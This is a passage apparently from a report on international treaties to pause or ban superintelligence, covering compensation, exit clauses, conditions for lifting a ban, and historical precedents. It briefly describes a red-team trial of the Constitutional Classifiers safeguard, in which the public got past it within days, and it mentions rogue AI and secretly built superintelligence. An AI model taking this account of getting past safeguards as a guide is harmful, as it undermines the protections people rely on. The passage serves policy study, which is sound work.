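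Another reply is that companies, governments, development banks and the United Nations already promote AI's benefits. No institution has the job of preventing superintelligence, so a treaty should concentrate on that. Adding money and technology transfer would give governments more to disagree about, and agreement might come too late. This is a strong practical argument if danger is close. It also answers part of the complaint about judgement, because governments could weigh the benefits before they sign. But once the treaty is in force, those other institutions can promote only what it permits, so a development bank could not fund a medical model if the treaty banned training it.

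Critics also argue that, whether or not a treaty has a benefits clause, sharing today's AI does not compensate anyone for losing what only superintelligence could provide. A woman with motor neurone disease may find a chatbot useful, but she needs a cure. Most of the clauses described so far would give her nothing that makes up for the delay.

Governments could try to offset the deaths caused by a delay by saving other lives. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best charities save a life for around $5,000. If a year's delay caused 19 million deaths, one of the illustrative figures for medicine, saving as many people at that price would cost $95 billion. Four American technology companies planned to invest more than seven times that in 2026. But the cheap opportunities would run out long before 19 million lives were saved. About 4.8 million children under five died in 2023, so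 preventing all of those deaths would offset only a quarter of the loss. It would also mostly help children in poor countries, and the woman waiting for a cure would be no better off.

NPT negotiators dealt with a small version of this problem. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives, which most members were giving up under the treaty. Article V promised those members any benefits of peaceful explosions at low cost. No country ever received an explosion under the article, because the method turned out to be uneconomic and to cause radioactive contamination. Still, the article shows how a treaty can promise members the benefits of a technology without letting them build it.

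A treaty on superintelligence could likewise promise every member a share of the proceeds and access to any cures if states later agreed that someone could build it safely. This promise would be worth a lot to a child but almost nothing to someone with a year to live, who could gain only from faster medical research or a shorter delay.

Supporters can also question whether a ban wrongs anyone in a way that requires compensation. If nobody may risk other people's lives without their consent, a patient whom advanced AI might have cured has lost only a chance that others had no duty to give her. This argument is convincing when the risk is high, but a government that blocked a nearly safe cure would need to justify that decision to its patients.

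### What a two-sided treaty could contain

A two-sided treaty would keep the limits on dangerous development and add rights and payments that members could rely on, though each addition addresses only part of the objection.

| Element | What it answers | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to publish regular estimates of benefits lost as well as risks avoided | Judgement | Both estimates would be rough |
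| A right to train specialised models that pass published safety tests, with a deadline and an appeal | Judgement; fairness to the sick | Tests may miss dangerous abilities |
| Compulsory payments into a fund for medical research | Fairness to the sick | Research may not find what superintelligence could |
| Cheap remote use of permitted models, with help to get online | Fairness to poorer countries; bargaining | Misuse, and dependence on suppliers |
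| Loss of access only after a finding that a member broke the rules | Bargaining | Suppliers lose a means of pressure |
| A share for every member in any superintelligence that states later allow | Fairness to poorer countries and the young; bargaining | Useless to people who die first; whoever controls it may break the promise |

The medical fund could be large by treaty standards without costing much. A levy of 1 per cent on the $725 billion that the four companies planned to invest in 2026 would raise about $7 billion a year. That is more than twenty times the Montreal fund's average annual budget for 2024 to 2026 ($965 million over the three years), and about 15 per cent of the US National Institutes of Health's annual spending. A halt would reduce investment in AI and therefore the money raised by the levy, so a fixed contribution from each rich country would be more reliable.

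The right to train specialised models would be less expensive but would reduce safety more. If the tests were too easy, developers could present general models as medical ones. The treaty could limit this by requiring advance approval of the training data and the range of tasks, as well as tests of the finished model. A narrow model trained on protein structures should be fairly easy to approve, but a general model that reads the whole medical literature and plans its own experiments should be harder to approve, even though patients might need it most.

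These additions would make a treaty more attractive to most countries, but the United States and China, whose signatures matter most, would pay for most of them. China might accept some, since Xi already promises AI to developing countries. Trump opposes any global scheme of regulation, and one that also obliged American companies to pay foreigners would have even less support in Washington. Dennis and colleagues suggest that countries could agree out of self-interest, because sharing AI can win them customers and allies. That might persuade both governments to provide cheap access to their own companies' models, though probably not to give up the power to withdraw it.

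## How a ban would end

A promise to share any superintelligence that states later allow is worth nothing if the ban never ends. A ban's drawbacks also depend largely on how long it lasts. At the illustrative figure of 19 million lives lost per year of delay, a five-year ban would mean about 95 million lives lost and a forty-year ban 760 million. Some drawbacks would grow faster than in proportion to the ban's length, because unused chips and ideas would accumulate and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller machines. The gain in safety would probably grow more slowly than the ban's length, because researchers would solve the easier problems first. But a ban that ended before they solved the hard ones could leave most of the danger in place.

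### Proposed periods

Proposals differ on when a pause should start and how long it should last. In the models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best pause usually begins once AGI exists and lasts from months to a few years. The MIRI draft would stop development before then, for "potentially decades". Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. But because nobody knows how hard alignment is, they want states to prepare for a long halt that leaders could shorten. They also expect governments to want years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power, even if researchers solved alignment quickly.

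The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A, which falls between these two. In this plan, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Gan summarises it, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. The pause can continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

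Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to close the gates to AGI and superintelligence, but in his conclusion he leaves open the option of going further "with strong safety guarantees" and after a global dialogue. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, slightly overstates this position by citing him for the view that people should never develop certain capabilities. Sanders's permanent ban is closer to that view.

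A company or country that pauses alone has less choice. In Gan's paper on risk ceilings, it does best either to use up its whole lead over the nearest rival in a single pause or not to pause at all. A pause that starts too early fails, because researchers learn too little from weak models to protect the final ones.

### How earlier treaties end

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, surveyed treaties on arms, climate and the ozone layer. None of them includes criteria for the whole treaty to lapse once its purpose has been achieved. They mainly set out how a state may withdraw before then.

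The arms treaties usually let a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The Paris Agreement on climate lets a member leave without giving a reason, on a year's notice, once the agreement has been in force for three years. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons adds an unusual safeguard. A state that is fighting a war when its notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. An AI treaty could copy this, since governments would most want to leave during a war.

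States could still end or leave a treaty that had no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can always end a treaty by unanimous consent. A state can also invoke an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances to withdraw, though the conditions are strict. Finke thinks those conditions might be met if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

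### Four tests for a lifting condition

Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for a stated reason to raise a treaty's limits, and proposes four tests for judging such a condition. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks the real risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. Verifiability is how easily members can agree that it has been met. Sovereignty is how much freedom it leaves each state to act on its own judgement. Precedent is how well similar conditions have worked before.

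The scores below assume a cap on training compute, signed by the NATO countries and China, whose members cannot switch off one another's chips.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
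| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not scored | Not scored | High | Medium |

A fixed end date is easy to check but is unrelated to the risk. Developers could spend the ban's last years preparing to race, and lobbyists would know when to press governments.

If ending the ban depended on a low incident count, someone who wanted the ban to continue could cause a few more incidents. One database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A year with few incidents would also show only that the permitted models were safe, and would be little evidence about the safety of stronger ones.

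Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the most accurate condition for ending a ban, but nobody has worked out how to measure it.

The ranking depends on how much each test counts. If low, medium and high are worth 1, 2 and 3 points and the tests have equal weights, the fixed time limit comes first among the six fully scored conditions, with 9 points. Finke expects states that fear AI as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s to care most about accuracy, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order, preparedness, which has hardly any track record, leads with 23 points, and the time limit gets 19.

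### Five years, then conditions

Finke's recommendation combines the two. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Members would have to agree to these conditions. If they failed to agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

Finke would impose limits on AI at once and postpone only the conditions for lifting them. The idea of settling part of an agreement later comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke would not delay the limits because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was being depleted.

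This is sensible, since negotiators could otherwise argue for years about evidence that does not exist yet. But it gives a lot of power to any member that wants to resume development. Such a member could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension, and the limits would presumably lapse. Finke suggests that a subset of members could decide instead, which would help against a small state but not against the United States or China.

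### Leaving early

Finke would also let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, mainly in case a country outside the treaty began to catch up. It recommends four months' notice, based on a scenario in which such a country acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier data centre in about four. Members who gave notice when construction began could therefore resume training by the time the outside country was ready. Four months is fairly short, since about seven in ten of a sample of 86 international agreements had longer notice periods.

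The calculation assumes a limit close to the size of today's frontier training runs. The MIRI draft sets a much lower limit, and by its figures 1,000 H100s could complete the largest legal run in under two weeks. An outsider with that many chips would not need a new gigawatt data centre, and even four months could be too slow.

The remaining members would want longer notice of a withdrawal, such as the one year in the MIRI draft. They could make a departing state surrender its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and they could add stronger barriers. Scher and colleagues suggest switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. These measures would make a sudden exit much less dangerous, but a great power might refuse to join a treaty that it could leave only by losing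 its AI clusters. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no one outside the treaty could realistically develop frontier AI.

### Two sets of lifting conditions

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would keep a prohibition in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Scientific consensus would be a fairly accurate test of safety. Scientists could all be wrong, but their agreement would be better evidence than a preset end date. Public buy-in is a separate requirement, since it measures consent rather than safety.

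The statement's conditions for ending the ban would be hard to verify, because it does not specify which scientists must agree or what share of them. Researchers disagree widely about the risk today, and if consensus meant 90 per cent agreement, a small minority could keep the ban in place indefinitely. It is also unclear which countries' publics must approve. Polls in China would be hard to trust, so a treaty might have to rely on votes in national legislatures, which are easy to check but may not reflect what people think.

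Countries would also lose some sovereignty, since one country's voters could hold back another's researchers. The nearest precedent is the Montreal Protocol, whose members review its limits at least every four years with the help of scientific panels. Those reviews have mostly led to tighter limits, so they offer little guidance on how to relax a limit.

Scher and colleagues suggest four possible conditions for ending a ban: an alignment field that has been solving relevant problems for years, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. Leaders could add others, such as a plan for unemployment. The draft treaty's article on duration includes none of these conditions and gives the treaty unlimited duration.

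The track record is the easiest of the four to make precise, because members could list the problems in advance. But researchers would have to build it on weak systems, since the treaty forbids strong ones, and methods that work on a weak model may fail on a superintelligence. The consensus condition has the same difficulty as the one in the statement. Members could easily confirm that a global project existed, but they would struggle to confirm that it was cautious. Any country whose participation was essential could also keep the ban in place by refusing to join.

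Requiring all four conditions would be safer but slower. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being met within 20 years, independently of the others, the chance of meeting all four would be only 41 per cent (0.8⁴). Even if all four were met, either the United States or China could keep the ban by using its veto on the treaty's council.

### Who would judge, and on what evidence

Finke considers a council of AI safety experts, which could estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the treaty. Governments might reject its verdict because they were more or less cautious than the experts, or because they cared more about unemployment. They would also need very precise estimates. At 19 million lives per year of delay, one more year of the ban saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than:

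19 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.24 percentage points

This calculation counts all deaths equally and ignores future generations. Bostrom's basic model assumes a higher death rate, and its threshold is about two percentage points when the risk is 10 per cent. Researchers' estimates of the risk differ by far more than either figure.

The council could instead judge whether narrower problems, chosen in advance, have been solved. Finke's examples include a mathematical proof that a system will not produce certain harmful outputs, a full account of the internal features that explain a model's behaviour, and resistance to testers who try to extract dangerous content. None would be enough alone, and many developers think such mathematical proofs are out of reach.

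Tests can also make a model seem safer than it is. Finke describes a trial of a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers, in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model answer ten harmful questions. None got it to answer all ten. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If passing the first trial had been the condition for lifting a ban, members would have lifted it too soon.

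Many people would have reasons to want AI development declared safe to resume even if it wasn't. Companies with idle chips and their investors would profit, and a government might expect to win the new race. Some patients with little time left might knowingly prefer the risk to waiting.

Falsely claiming that it was too early to end the ban would help a country that needed time to catch up, or one with a secret project that wanted everyone else to keep obeying. It would also protect the jobs of the treaty's staff, and the sales of companies whose older models would otherwise face new competition. Deciding which evidence will count before anyone knows whom it will favour would reduce these temptations. Finke proposes starting with a survey of American and Chinese experts on which risks matter and how to address them, and expects their first answers to conflict.

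### Would a temporary ban become permanent?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that a brief moratorium might become a "de facto permaban", which would forfeit most of the long-term future's potential. The history of whaling supports this worry. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from 1986 and to reconsider by 1990 after a scientific assessment. Its scientists developed a cautious method for setting catch limits and recommended it unanimously. The commission declined to adopt it in 1993, and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned in protest. A year later the commission accepted the method but kept the moratorium, which is still in force.

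A fixed term doesn't guarantee an end either. In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. Parliament has extended it repeatedly, and it was still in force two decades later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a first term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members made it permanent. Most of them wanted that, so a permanent treaty isn't necessarily a failure.

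### Or would it collapse early?

Bess (2020) would welcome an indefinite postponement but writes in *Plan B for Strong AI* that "the historical track record suggests that we shouldn't bank on it". *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* likewise says a complete and permanent pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades. The race could then resume in a worse political climate, with a sudden jump in capability. The longer the pause lasted, the more likely it would be that somebody secretly built superintelligence.

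Military pressure has ended short pauses before. In late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and within two months exploded the largest bomb ever built.

Formal treaties on the great powers' own weapons have lasted longer, though not for the eighty years that some supporters of an AI ban mention. The Washington Naval Treaty lasted 13 years, until Japan's withdrawal ended it. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, lasted 15 years, but Russia suspended its participation for the last three. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew to build missile defences. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after 31 years,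 citing Russian violations.

AI agreements might end even sooner, judging by Gan's model. In its main example, voluntary cooperation ends after about 18 months. It lasts 25.5 months if both sides also commit to matching, verified safety research. These figures are illustrative, but both are well short of the 60 months that the pause in Plan A is meant to last.

Whether a ban becomes permanent or collapses probably depends on how much powerful governments still want what it forbids. The whaling moratorium survived because few of them wanted to hunt whales, and those that did found ways out. Norway resumed commercial whaling under a formal objection, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019. Powerful governments would probably still want superintelligence, as they do weapons, so early collapse seems the greater danger for a treaty signed soon. That could change if the public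 came to see AI as monstrous, or if narrow AI supplied most of the medicine and wealth that people had hoped for.

Guarding against a permanent ban tends to make it more likely that the ban ends too early, and vice versa. An expiry date makes a permanent ban less likely but makes it easy for any impatient member to leave. Requiring both the United States and China to agree before the limits are lifted makes an early end harder, but also lets either of them prolong the ban for selfish reasons. Finke would raise the compute limit in a series of steps, which makes each decision smaller. Members could examine the models trained at one level before allowing the next, and stop if they found something alarming. This works only if danger grows gradually enough for members to notice it at one step before it becomes catastrophic at the next.
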